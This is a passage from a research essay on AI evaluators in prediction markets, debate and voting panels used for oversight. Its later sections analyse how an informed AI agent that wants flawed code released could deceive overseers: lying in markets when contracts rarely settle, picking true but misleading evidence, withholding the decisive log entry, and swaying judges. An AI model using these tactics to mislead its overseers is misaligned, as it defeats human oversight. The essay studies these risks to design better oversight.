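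Estimates of how much insiders take from prediction markets are rough. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened Polymarket's records from 2023 to early 2026. According to Nechepurenko's summary, they scored each pairing of an account with a market on five features: the size of the bet compared with other people's, its size compared with the account's usual bets, its profit, its timing before the event, and how far the account bet in one direction. More than 210,000 pairs looked suspicious, with about $143 million of unusual profit between them. That is about 1 per cent of the $13.76 billion traded on the platform from 2023 to 2025. Because the screen counts profit, it is more likely to flag lucky gamblers than unlucky ones, so the total probably includes a good deal of luck. The screen would also miss insiders who kept their bets small.

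By contrast, about two thirds of the accounts in the study by Gómez-Cram and his colleagues lost money. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, from November 2026, the top 1 per cent of accounts took 91 per cent of the profits from bets on the US midterm elections, roughly $23 million, and more than half of all accounts lost money. Most of those profits presumably went to skilled or lucky bettors, since few people have inside information about an election. People evidently keep betting despite such losses, which keep market makers and professional forecasters in business.

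### Who would pay in a market of AI evaluators

Bartlett and O'Hara put the condition for a market maker to stay as

*s* + (1 − *α*)*σ* ≥ *αℓ*

Here *α* is the share of contracts that informed traders buy, and *ℓ* is the market maker's loss on each of those. *σ* is its gain from overpayment on each contract that other traders buy, and *s* is what it charges per contract for its service. On Kalshi, *s* is too small to cover *αℓ*, and other traders' overpayment makes up the difference.

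Suppose a market maker with no subsidy offers the contract on the flaw in the code, starting at 50 cents, and the ten models are equally likely to trade. The privileged agent trades a tenth of the contracts, and the market maker loses 50 cents on each, or 5 cents averaged over all contracts. If the market maker charges a fee of 3 cents per contract, as on Kalshi, it breaks even only if the other nine traders overpay by 2.2 cents per contract. But the nine are competent evaluators who are right 70 per cent of the time, so at a price of 50 cents they gain an average of 20 cents per contract, and *σ* is −20.

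The market maker would therefore have to charge 23 cents and sell the contract at 73. An evaluator that puts the chance of a flaw at 70 per cent won't buy at that price. Once the evaluators leave, the market maker is selling only to the agent and would lose money at any price below a dollar. Even without the agent, the price would be 70 cents, and the evaluators would make no profit to cover the cost of their tests. So a market with only competent traders fails even without the privileged agent, and adding the agent makes the failure worse.

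Someone has to be willing to lose money to the informed traders, and the obvious candidate is the developer, which could subsidise a market maker of the kind Hanson designed. It could also give some models budgets to trade at random, which would cost it just as surely because the informed traders would end up with the money. In Fishman and Hagerty's example, about 50 per cent more noise trading was enough to keep all ten professionals at work alongside the insider.

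The losers might also be biased evaluators, like the optimists on Kalshi. Models can misjudge when not to trade, as Erlei and Meub's buyers did when they kept dealing with sellers who cheated them. But this source of money would be hard to rely on. Kalshi's optimists bet their own money and new ones keep arriving, whereas a developer that saw one of its models losing steadily would retrain or replace it. Each correction would remove some of the income that supported the other evaluators. Until it was corrected, the biased model would push the verdict in the wrong direction.

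An automated market maker also changes which human evidence is relevant. It cannot withdraw when trading turns one-sided, because the developer has agreed in advance to bear the loss. The survival of Kalshi's market makers is therefore weak evidence that AI evaluators would keep participating, because the evaluators' position is closer to that of the analysts. The evidence on analysts is confounded, but it suggests that insider trading crowds some of them out and makes prices less accurate where many analysts were available to do the work.

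## Whether AI evaluators keep contributing their own judgement

A developer can stop AI evaluators from leaving, but an evaluator that stays may add nothing of its own. In a market, the price may never reflect its information. In a discussion, it may hide its disagreement, and on a jury it may repeat errors that other jurors have already made. Several experiments in 2026 measured these failures in language models. None was designed to compare the same group with and without a privileged agent, so they mainly show how much independent judgement could be crowded out and how readily models give it up.

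### Signals that never reach the price

In Galanis's markets, the three models each started with £1,000 and took turns trading with a market maker that used Hanson's rule. They traded on a claim, such as that a company's profits would exceed a million, whose truth depended on three yes-or-no signals. Each trader saw two of the signals in the hardest design and one in the others. Rational traders would move the price to the claim's true value in every design.

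The first 1,772 markets ran in January 2026 with twelve teams of mostly small models. In April, Galanis ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the leading models. The last two columns of the table show the share of markets whose final price was within 10 cents of the truth.

| Design | The claim is true if | Actual signals | Median probability of the right answer, January | Close to the truth, four most capable January teams | Close to the truth, April models |
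|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | all yes | almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are yes | two yes, one no | almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are yes | all yes | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | exactly two are yes | all yes | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better in every design except the hardest, where they mostly became more cautious. Only 10 per cent of their markets in that design ended more than 90 cents from the truth, compared with 30 per cent for all the January teams, but 66 per cent ended within 10 cents of 50, up from 38 per cent. Every trader held useful evidence, but little of it reached the price in those markets, so a privileged agent would have had little to crowd out.

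The medium and hard designs come close to a comparison with and without a privileged agent. Both have the same rule and the same division of signals, but in the medium design the third trader's "no" settles the claim. The April models got close to the truth in all 144 medium markets and in only about half of the hard ones, which supports the view that a decisive informant makes a market more accurate. However, the designs also differ in the right answer, which is "no" in the medium design and "yes" in the hard one. The traders were also given their signals, so they had no research to cut back. And once the third trader has corrected the price, the final price does not show what the other two contributed.

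The medium design also shows how an honest trader can lose to an informed one. If all the traders act on their honest beliefs, the second raises the price from 25 to 50 cents because its signal is "yes", and loses £41. The third then moves the price to zero and gains £69. The second trader makes no mistake, but a developer that rewarded only its profit on that question would penalise it for reporting its evidence.

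A model's trading profit was about £14 higher for each extra point it scored on the capability index that Galanis used, and £11 lower for each extra point in its group's average. The market maker's subsidy would have given traders an average gain of £25 each if the price had reached the truth in every market. Instead they lost an average of £46 each, and only one of the eight January models, Gemini 3 Flash, made a profit. So a subsidy that would reward rational traders does not guarantee that real models profit from taking part, and many would have done better not to trade.

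In half of the markets, traders could also post public comments. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their comments 40. This difference is weak evidence of secrecy, because a note that justifies a trade needs more words. Galanis therefore had another model check whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, left it out or misstated it. Traders concealed more in the more complex designs. They followed no clear plan in doing so, since telling them to think ahead made little difference, and the first two traders were no more candid at their own last trade, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Allowing comments did not make prices more accurate.

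### When a correct minority can win a discussion

A trader has a financial reason to keep quiet, but models also keep quiet when no money is at stake. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when this silence leaves a group stuck on a wrong answer. In their mathematical model, each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and agents see only one another's statements. Four kinds of behaviour drive the discussion:

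- Withholding: an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with probability *c*.
- Internalisation: an agent that has withheld its dissent adopts the majority's answer as its own belief, with probability *a*.
- Reconsideration: an agent that states its own belief may think again, and is more likely to do so the more disagreement it sees.
- Correction: an agent that thinks again ends up with the right answer more often than the wrong one.

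The last two combine into a net correction rate, *g*, which is the rate at which visible disagreement moves agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away from it.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong, and take 100 agents who privately hold the right answer. All of them face a wrong majority. On average 100*c* withhold their dissent, and 100*ca* of those come to believe the wrong answer. The other 100(1 − *c*) speak up, which produces a net gain of 100(1 − *c*)*g* agents with the right belief. The correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)*g* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* has to be below a threshold:

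*c*\* = *g* / (*g* + *a*)

If *g* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 per cent. When agents withhold dissent 40 per cent of the time, the 100 lose 20 and gain 36. When agents withhold it 70 per cent of the time, the 100 lose 35 and gain only 18, so the right answer dies out.

Silence by itself does no lasting harm, because if agents never internalised what they said, *a* would be zero and the threshold would be 100 per cent. Above the threshold, a group ends up right only if enough of its members start out right. Below it, recovery can be slow. At the rates above, with 40 per cent withholding and each agent seeing three others, a large group in which a tenth of the agents start out right needs more than ten rounds before half are right.

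### A hiring panel with scattered evidence

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated hiring panel of five copies of a model, which chose between two candidates. All five read a briefing with three findings favouring the weaker candidate and one favouring the stronger. Informed agents also had four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, enough to identify the better choice. The other agents had only two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the evidence each could see still favoured the weaker candidate. The number of informed agents varied from zero to three. Over three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one finding per round. Each was also asked separately for the answer it would give in private.

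The researchers ran nine models under three conditions. The first told agents to answer honestly and added, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." The second asked them to value cohesion, and the third did neither. Pressure to agree raised the rate of withholding. The further that rate rose above a group's own threshold, the less the group gained from discussion over a simple vote taken beforehand.

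To check that withholding caused the loss, the researchers altered the public answers of four of the models. When they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, discussion brought almost no gain. When they instead used each agent's private answer, only GPT-4o mini improved, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent than the others, but they still exceeded their thresholds under all three instructions because they internalised the majority's answer more often. The researchers also ran six models with reasoning switched off or reduced, and discussion helped all six more in that setting. Reasoning models also tended to share the findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive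 evidence and gained more from discussion.

The measure of withholding counts every round in which an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority then publicly agreed with it, even if new evidence had changed its mind. In the reasoning models, the visible evidence and the agent's private answer both favoured the majority in most of these rounds. In many of the rounds counted as withholding, the agent may therefore have been persuaded, sometimes by a misleading selection of evidence. The instruction to speak honestly would do little to prevent such persuasion.

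The theory also leaves out evidence that changes minds directly. It underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, which they did when members shared their private findings. The link between withholding and the gain from discussion also appeared in two further sets of questions but was unclear in a third, where groups gained from discussion even though the theory predicted no recovery.

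### An informed agent against the majority, or leading it

Suppose the model with the training logs correctly judges the code to be flawed, while the other nine judge it clean. It has little reason to change its answer, but each evaluator it persuades must also speak up. If those evaluators fall silent and return to the majority view, the information is lost. The privileged agent is then the one that loses influence, as in the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied.

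An agent is much more likely to voice dissent when it can show clear evidence for it. Across the four sets of questions that Mansuri and colleagues used, models withheld dissent least when each private clue ruled out one of the options. They withheld it most on medical cases in which up to three of the five agents held the one clue that changed the diagnosis, because that clue looked weak beside the shared description of the patient. A log entry that plainly records the flaw resembles a clue that rules out an option, while one that needs interpretation resembles the medical clue.

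*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* describes a case in which two models revised their forecasts towards that of a lone dissenter. Three models forecast whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November. Two put the chance at 97 per cent, relying on coverage of a summit on 15 August. The third put it at 3 per cent because that summit was already over and the question was about a further meeting. After the models exchanged arguments, the first two checked the dates and dropped to 7 and 8 per cent. They could check because all three models had access to the evidence. If only one of ten evaluators has read a log, the other nine cannot check it in this way.

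The privileged agent may also be wrong, for instance if it has misread an old log entry. If most of the evaluators follow it, those who still disagree are the correct minority, and the threshold now applies to them. The agent's standing probably makes their position worse. Suppose that evaluators who give way to a known insider adopt its answer 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. With *g* still at 0.6, the threshold falls from 55 to 40 per cent. Evaluators are also likely to withhold dissent more often from an insider than from an equal. Mansuri and colleagues measured neither effect. They varied the number of informed agents, but mostly report results for all the groups together, and none of their agents knew who was informed. The nearest evidence comes from Kawamura and Vlaseros's experiment, in which people deferred too much to the expert.

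### Nine judges with the information of two

Evaluators that vote without talking cannot silence one another, but each may still have little to add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

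The effective number of evaluators is the number of fully independent judges who would carry as much information as the panel. If every judge's errors vary equally and every two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average error of *k* judges has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one judge. For *n* independent judges the figure is 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

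The mean correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. The same formula gives 1.95 for five judges, and the average across all possible groups of five was 1.96. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation would never bring the total to 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 questions. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Removing any one of six particular judges made the panel more accurate. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2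 per cent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a statistical model of their mistakes, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Later studies found similar results on other panels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kinds of question and found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent ones. The same judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people when the study measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, instead of how often it chose the majority label. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 judges were so closely correlated that no number of similar judges could be worth more than about two independent ones, or 1.4 on a set of questions that GPT-4 had labelled.

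More capable judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found even higher error correlations, from 0.66 to 0.97, in juries built by sampling a single model repeatedly. Five samples of the smallest model were right 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for one.

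A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they did better than any one of them alone. Kohli's comparison with the best judge is also a demanding test, because a developer usually cannot tell in advance which judge will be best.

### What it costs to lose judges who share their errors

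Exit does much less harm when evaluators share errors. We can redo the earlier example of nine evaluators, each right 70 per cent of the time, using the correlation from Kohli's panel and the method Yang and colleagues used to predict their juries' accuracy. The method assumes that questions differ in difficulty, so an evaluator's chance of being right varies between questions around an average of 70 per cent, by just enough to produce the observed correlation. For repeated samples of one model, its predictions were typically off by less than a percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine. It is a rougher approximation for a mixed panel.

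| Majority verdict of | Right if errors are independent | Right if errors have a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine evaluators | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| Five evaluators, after four exit | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| Five evaluators and four who guess | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| Nine evaluators and an agent that knows the answer | 93.8% | 77.0% |
| Five evaluators and an agent that knows the answer | 90.3% | 78.4% |

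Losing four of the nine evaluators lowers accuracy by 6.4 percentage points when their errors are independent, but by only 0.7 when their errors are shared. Shared errors therefore greatly weaken the case against admitting the privileged agent. In the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors and a verdict that followed the agent whenever it knew the answer, an agent that drove out four evaluators had to know the answer to 39 per cent of the questions to make up for their loss. With shared errors, it has to know only 2.5 per cent. If the four stay and guess instead of leaving, the share it has to know falls from 59 to 7.5 per cent.

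Panels of copies of one model are the most likely to have several members stop contributing their own judgement at once, because the copies face identical costs, but this may also matter least for such panels. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, nine copies are worth 1.1 independent judges, and five are worth almost the same.

When evaluators leave a mixed panel, the effect depends on which ones leave. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, whose errors were largely different. The eleven models together were equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, and the six leading models to only 1.88. Without the small models, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 91.5 to 90.0 per cent on one set of questions and from 71.3 to 67.3 per cent on another. If a privileged agent discourages the weakest evaluators first, because they have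 the least chance of earning anything, the panel could lose about half of its independent information even if all of its best members stay.

A developer that kept only the most accurate judges would risk the same loss. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed had ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements had ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. Yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and the diversity of their errors, measured in equivalent human judges, rose by 25 to 56 per cent.

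### One informed vote among shared errors

When evaluators tend to make the same errors, the informed agent does better with five evaluators than with nine, because it has fewer mistaken votes to overcome. Even with five, its single vote raises accuracy only from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 questions, and one more vote could not have changed any of those verdicts.

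In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied a similar case on panels that judged code, replacing one judge's vote with a signal from another source, such as test results. The panel's effective number of votes barely changed, but its verdicts improved. All of the improvement came on questions that the panel had been deciding by a single vote, because changing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. Accuracy on those questions rose by 10 to 23 percentage points in the main experiments. A developer that judged the new source by the effective number of votes would have concluded that it added little.

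The agent can do more if it shows its evidence to the other judges. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) had three small models judge factual claims from memory. When a false claim contained a wrong number, all three accepted it about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When it contained a wrong name, they did so 18 times as often. When the same models could read a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. The references were correct by design, so this result is a best case. In the code review, the equivalent would be the tenth model sharing an authentic log entry, which could change all nine other votes, including on questions where the nine would otherwise have been wrong together.

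## Debate and markets when the informed agent may want to mislead

A model that has read the training logs may not want the other participants to reach the right verdict, and if so it will not show them the decisive entry. Its training may have rewarded it whenever a system passed review, or the system under review may be a copy of it. The argument for letting insiders trade in a market does not assume that they are honest, because an insider profits by moving the price towards the truth. But it does assume that someone will eventually establish the truth and pay traders accordingly, and that the insider cares more about that payment than about the verdict. Either assumption can fail in AI oversight.

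### What a lie costs

Suppose the code has a flaw, the agent knows it, and the agent wants the developer to release the code anyway. In Hanson's market, with *b* at 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, the agent would earn 69 dollars by moving the price to a dollar. If it moves the price to 10 cents, it loses 161 dollars, so it ends up 230 dollars worse off than if it had traded honestly. An agent that values release at more than 230 dollars, in money or in whatever reward it seeks, does better by lying. Raising *b* makes lying more expensive, but it raises the developer's maximum loss in the same proportion. Pushing the price down to 10 cents always costs the agent 3.3 times that maximum loss.

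The agent bears this cost only if the contract settles. If the developer can investigate only one contract in ten, picks it at random and refunds the trades on the rest, the expected cost of the lie falls to 23 dollars. If nobody can ever establish whether the flaw was there, the contract never settles and the lie costs the agent nothing.

Even when contracts do settle, a trader with a stake in the verdict can make the price less reliable. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the example of a vaccine maker that trades in a market on how bad the flu season will be, while health officials use the price to decide how many doses to buy. In their model, Alice trades first, Bob trades second, and Alice gains from a high final price. In one numerical case, the probability of the event given Alice's private evidence is either 54 or 64 per cent. If it is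 54 and she reports 64, her expected trading profit falls by 0.021, but she gains 0.1 from the higher final price if Bob believes her. She would therefore lie if Bob trusted her report, and Bob can work this out, so he does not believe a report of 64.

Alice can still convey her information by overstating it. If her evidence is strong and she reports about 75 per cent, she gives up 0.028 in expected profit to gain 0.1. If her evidence is weak, the same report would lower her expected profit by the full 0.1, so she has no reason to make it. Bob can therefore treat a report of 75 per cent as a sign of strong evidence and infer that the probability her evidence supports is 64 per cent.

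The same logic can make a biased agent credible in the code review. Suppose everyone knows that release is worth 500 dollars to the agent. If the agent pushes the price below 0.7 cents, the others can believe that the code is clean, because pushing it that low would cost the agent more than 500 dollars if the code were flawed. An agent that knows the code is clean gives up nothing by doing so. This works only if the contract settles, the others know roughly how much the agent has at stake, and the agent can pay a loss of about 430 dollars.

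Bob can no longer rely on Alice's report when he knows only that she *may* have a stake. Chen and colleagues prove that if the possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium lets an honest trader with strong evidence distinguish itself from a self-interested trader with weak evidence. The honest trader has no reason to lose money by exaggerating, so it reports 64 per cent, and the self-interested trader would report the same. An honest agent that has read the logs would lose influence in the same way if the other evaluators suspected it of wanting a particular verdict.

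### A market that pays for changing the judge's mind

Hubinger's market pays out on what the judge finally believes, so it doesn't need an event to settle the bets. *AI safety via market making* explains the idea through a trader who can buy contracts on a claim and then act to change how likely it is. The trader profits most by moving the probability as far as possible from the current price. The bettor suspected of using a hair dryer on the temperature sensor would have been doing this in an ordinary market. In Hubinger's market, the claim is about the judge's own opinion, so the trader uses arguments to change that opinion. If the price is 30 cents, an argument that leaves the judge 80 per cent sure earns 50 cents per contract, whether or not the argument is true.

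Later arguments protect the judge against earlier false ones. Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for moving the judge in either direction, so if the judge has come to believe a lie, the adversary can earn more by exposing it. Hubinger would also let the adversary question and inspect a saved copy of itself from the earlier round to look for contradictions. If lies were always exposed, they would not change the judge's final opinion, and the adversary would have no reason to tell them. He accepts that some judges may find a false argument more convincing than any true one, in which case the process settles on the falsehood.

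Exposing a lie works only if the judge can tell the exposure from another lie. When only one model can read the logs, "the log records a flaw" and "that was a lie, the log is clean" are equally hard to check. An agent can also mislead the judge without inventing evidence. A commenter on the post imagined an adversary helping a judge estimate the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary reveals two of them, 20 and 30, and claims to have picked them at random, so the judge expects a total of about 2,500. The numbers are genuine, but they are among the largest, and the true total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that a further argument should undo the deception. That requires someone who can show how the adversary chose the numbers.

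The protection disappears entirely if the agent has a stake in the verdict. Hubinger's adversary has no preference between "flaw" and "no flaw", so it keeps looking for arguments that would move the judge. An agent that wanted the code released would stop arguing as soon as the judge wrongly believed there was no flaw. The trader in Gho and colleagues' experiment can move the probability only through persuasion, although they present market making as a way to replace a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives.

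Many questions in oversight have no agreed answer even in principle, and models seem willing to argue against their own views on them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the opinions of four models on 145 moral and other contested questions. They then described to each model a judge who held the opposite opinion and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. In the debates that followed, the actual judge was instructed to be objective, and the models won more often when they defended what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. So the quality of an argument doesn't reliably show whether the debater believes it.

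### Debaters who know more than the judge

Most experiments on debate study a gap in information or ability between the debaters and the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let both debaters read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and debate helped the judge answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects, or none, when a weak judge could see the same material as the debaters. In both studies, the two debaters had the same evidence, so each could check the other's claims.

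Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

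| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
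| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions; the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Later rebuttals added nothing to the gain from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can evaluate the solution better than the judge can alone, and when the judge treats the critic's opinion as a claim to check. They stress that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

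In the last two pairings, the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. This is a measured case of an overseer reducing its effort, although the critic had no privileged information. Some of the evidence is thin, since the figures for code come from samples of about 20 transcripts per verdict type. The judges' overall scores did not fall, because these critics were about as accurate as the judges and gave their honest opinion. A critic that wanted to mislead would more easily mislead a judge that had stopped checking. Even the judges in the other three pairings ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, and they could check its claims against the problem, which they could not do if the claims were about a log they hadn't seen.

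In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

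Reading a debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, raising people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. When the final question concerned a related point instead of the one debated, the improvement was not statistically significant. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Results were mixed for models judging without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance.

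Weighted voting worked best for groups of human judges, raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining model judges brought a significant gain. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. These debates were between equals, so a correct minority could well do worse in an unequal one.

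### One debater who knows more than the other

Theory has gone further than experiment on debaters who do not know each other's evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) consider a judge who knows nothing about the matter and two debaters who each want only to win. Each debater has a set of arguments, and the judge can check any argument they make. The judge wants the better-supported side to win and announces in advance how the arguments will determine the winner.

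In their private-information games, the debaters may not know which arguments the other holds. The judge draws up a random ranking of all the arguments that either side might make, publishes it, and awards victory to whoever presents the higher-ranked argument. Each debater then does best by presenting its own highest-ranked argument, whatever the other holds. If the side that should win has *w* arguments and the other has *l*, the wrong side holds the top-ranked one with probability

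*l* / (*w* + *l*)

Heckett and Conitzer's main example is a politician who asks two economists for four historical cases each, one arguing for raising the minimum wage and the other against. One economist can draw on 32 supporting cases and the other on eight. Both can supply four, but the first has 35,960 possible sets of four to choose from and the second has only 70. If the politician ranked all the sets at random and sided with whoever could present the highest-ranked one, she would pick the wrong economist about 0.2 per cent of the time. The ranking need not have anything to do with economics, because the result depends only on how many sets each side can choose from. By the same calculation, a judge would err in one debate out of 101, on average, if one side had 10,000 possible arguments and the other had 100.

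If each economist knew all the cases available to the other, the judge could get the error below 0.004 per cent with a different rule. The judge marks a small random selection of arguments and lets marked arguments beat unmarked ones. For every pair of marked arguments, a coin toss in advance decides which would win. If the weaker side holds one marked argument and the stronger side holds ten, the chance that none of the ten beats it is 1 in 1,024. But the stronger side can pick the winning argument only if it knows which argument it faces, and in a private-information game it may not.

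No rule can fully make up for this ignorance. Heckett and Conitzer construct games in which every rule has an error of at least *l*/(2*w*), so the ranking rule's error is at most twice that of the best rule. In these games, the stronger debater holds every argument but cannot tell which ones the weaker debater has. The weaker debater copies the strategy of a debater who holds every argument, and sometimes it has the argument that this strategy requires.

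Extra evidence can hurt the side that should win. In one game based on rock-paper-scissors, the weaker debater holds one of three arguments and the stronger debater holds the one that beats it, so the judge can always choose correctly. If the stronger debater gets all three arguments, it no longer knows which one to use, and the judge errs at least one time in six under any decision rule.

These guarantees do not carry over easily to the privileged agent. The ranking rule favours the side with more arguments, but the log contains only one decisive argument. If an honest agent had only that entry and its opponent had nine true but minor points in the code's favour, the agent would win one debate in ten. If the log records a flaw and a dishonest agent argues for release, the judge's rule gives the agent no reason to reveal the flaw, which is the best argument against release. Its opponent cannot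 present the entry either, so the side that should win may have fewer arguments.

### Ten small models, some of them adversaries

Heckett and Conitzer's debaters cannot invent evidence, because the judge checks it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) includes groups in which some participants were told to mislead the rest. The groups consisted of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Honest copies tried to pick the true answer, while adversaries were told to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

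The market used Hanson's rule with *b* set to 100, and the copies traded in three rounds. Each copy started with 100 dollars and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions. It bought its chosen answer only if its stated confidence was above the price, and it spent a share of its money equal to the difference. In the debate, which had no separate judge, each copy gave an answer with a short reason, read the others' responses and answered again.

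| Honest copies | Adversaries | Market right | Debate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the copies were honest, although the margins of error overlap in both of those rows. With a single honest copy, debate fell to 44.0 per cent and the market only to 59.6 per cent, and this gap is well outside the margins of error. Begin and colleagues explain that misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than the honest copies could correct them.

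A single copy alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time, so the market of ten did no better than one copy. The errors of honest copies had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and markets of 40 did no better than markets of five. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer evaluators preferred. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger. Mixing model families lowered the correlation to 0.40. Begin and colleagues report 67.6 per cent accuracy both for a market of ten honest copies and for a market of nine honest copies and one adversary. An appendix gives 68.0 per cent for the all-honest market. These results do not show that one adversary harms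 a market.

The market probably held up against many adversaries partly because money changed hands after every question. Copies that bet against the truth lost their budgets, and the honest ones had more to spend on the next question. Begin and colleagues emphasise another cause, that a price becomes steadily more expensive to move the further it is pushed. To test this, they used a program that knew the right answer and skipped the adversaries' bets whenever that answer already cost more than 65 cents. Accuracy rose to 77.2 per cent with two honest copies and 75.2 per cent with one. But the adversaries did not choose to hold back themselves. The copies also placed very large bets, because they stated confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 almost regardless of how often they were right, and Begin and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound.

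The experiment was also limited because the copies followed a fixed betting rule, did not try to work out what others knew, and faced only questions with two possible answers. Questions about misconceptions may also produce more shared errors than most. For crowding out, the main limit is that the adversaries had a motive to mislead but no privileged information. They were copies of the same model as the honest participants, so when they misjudged the truth, betting against their own judgement helped the market. A copy that is right 70 per cent of the time would do this on about three questions in ten. An adversary that had read the answer would never make that mistake, and it could cite evidence that no honest copy could check. Begin and colleagues' figures may therefore understate the harm that a privileged adversary would do.

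### When a manipulator improves the price

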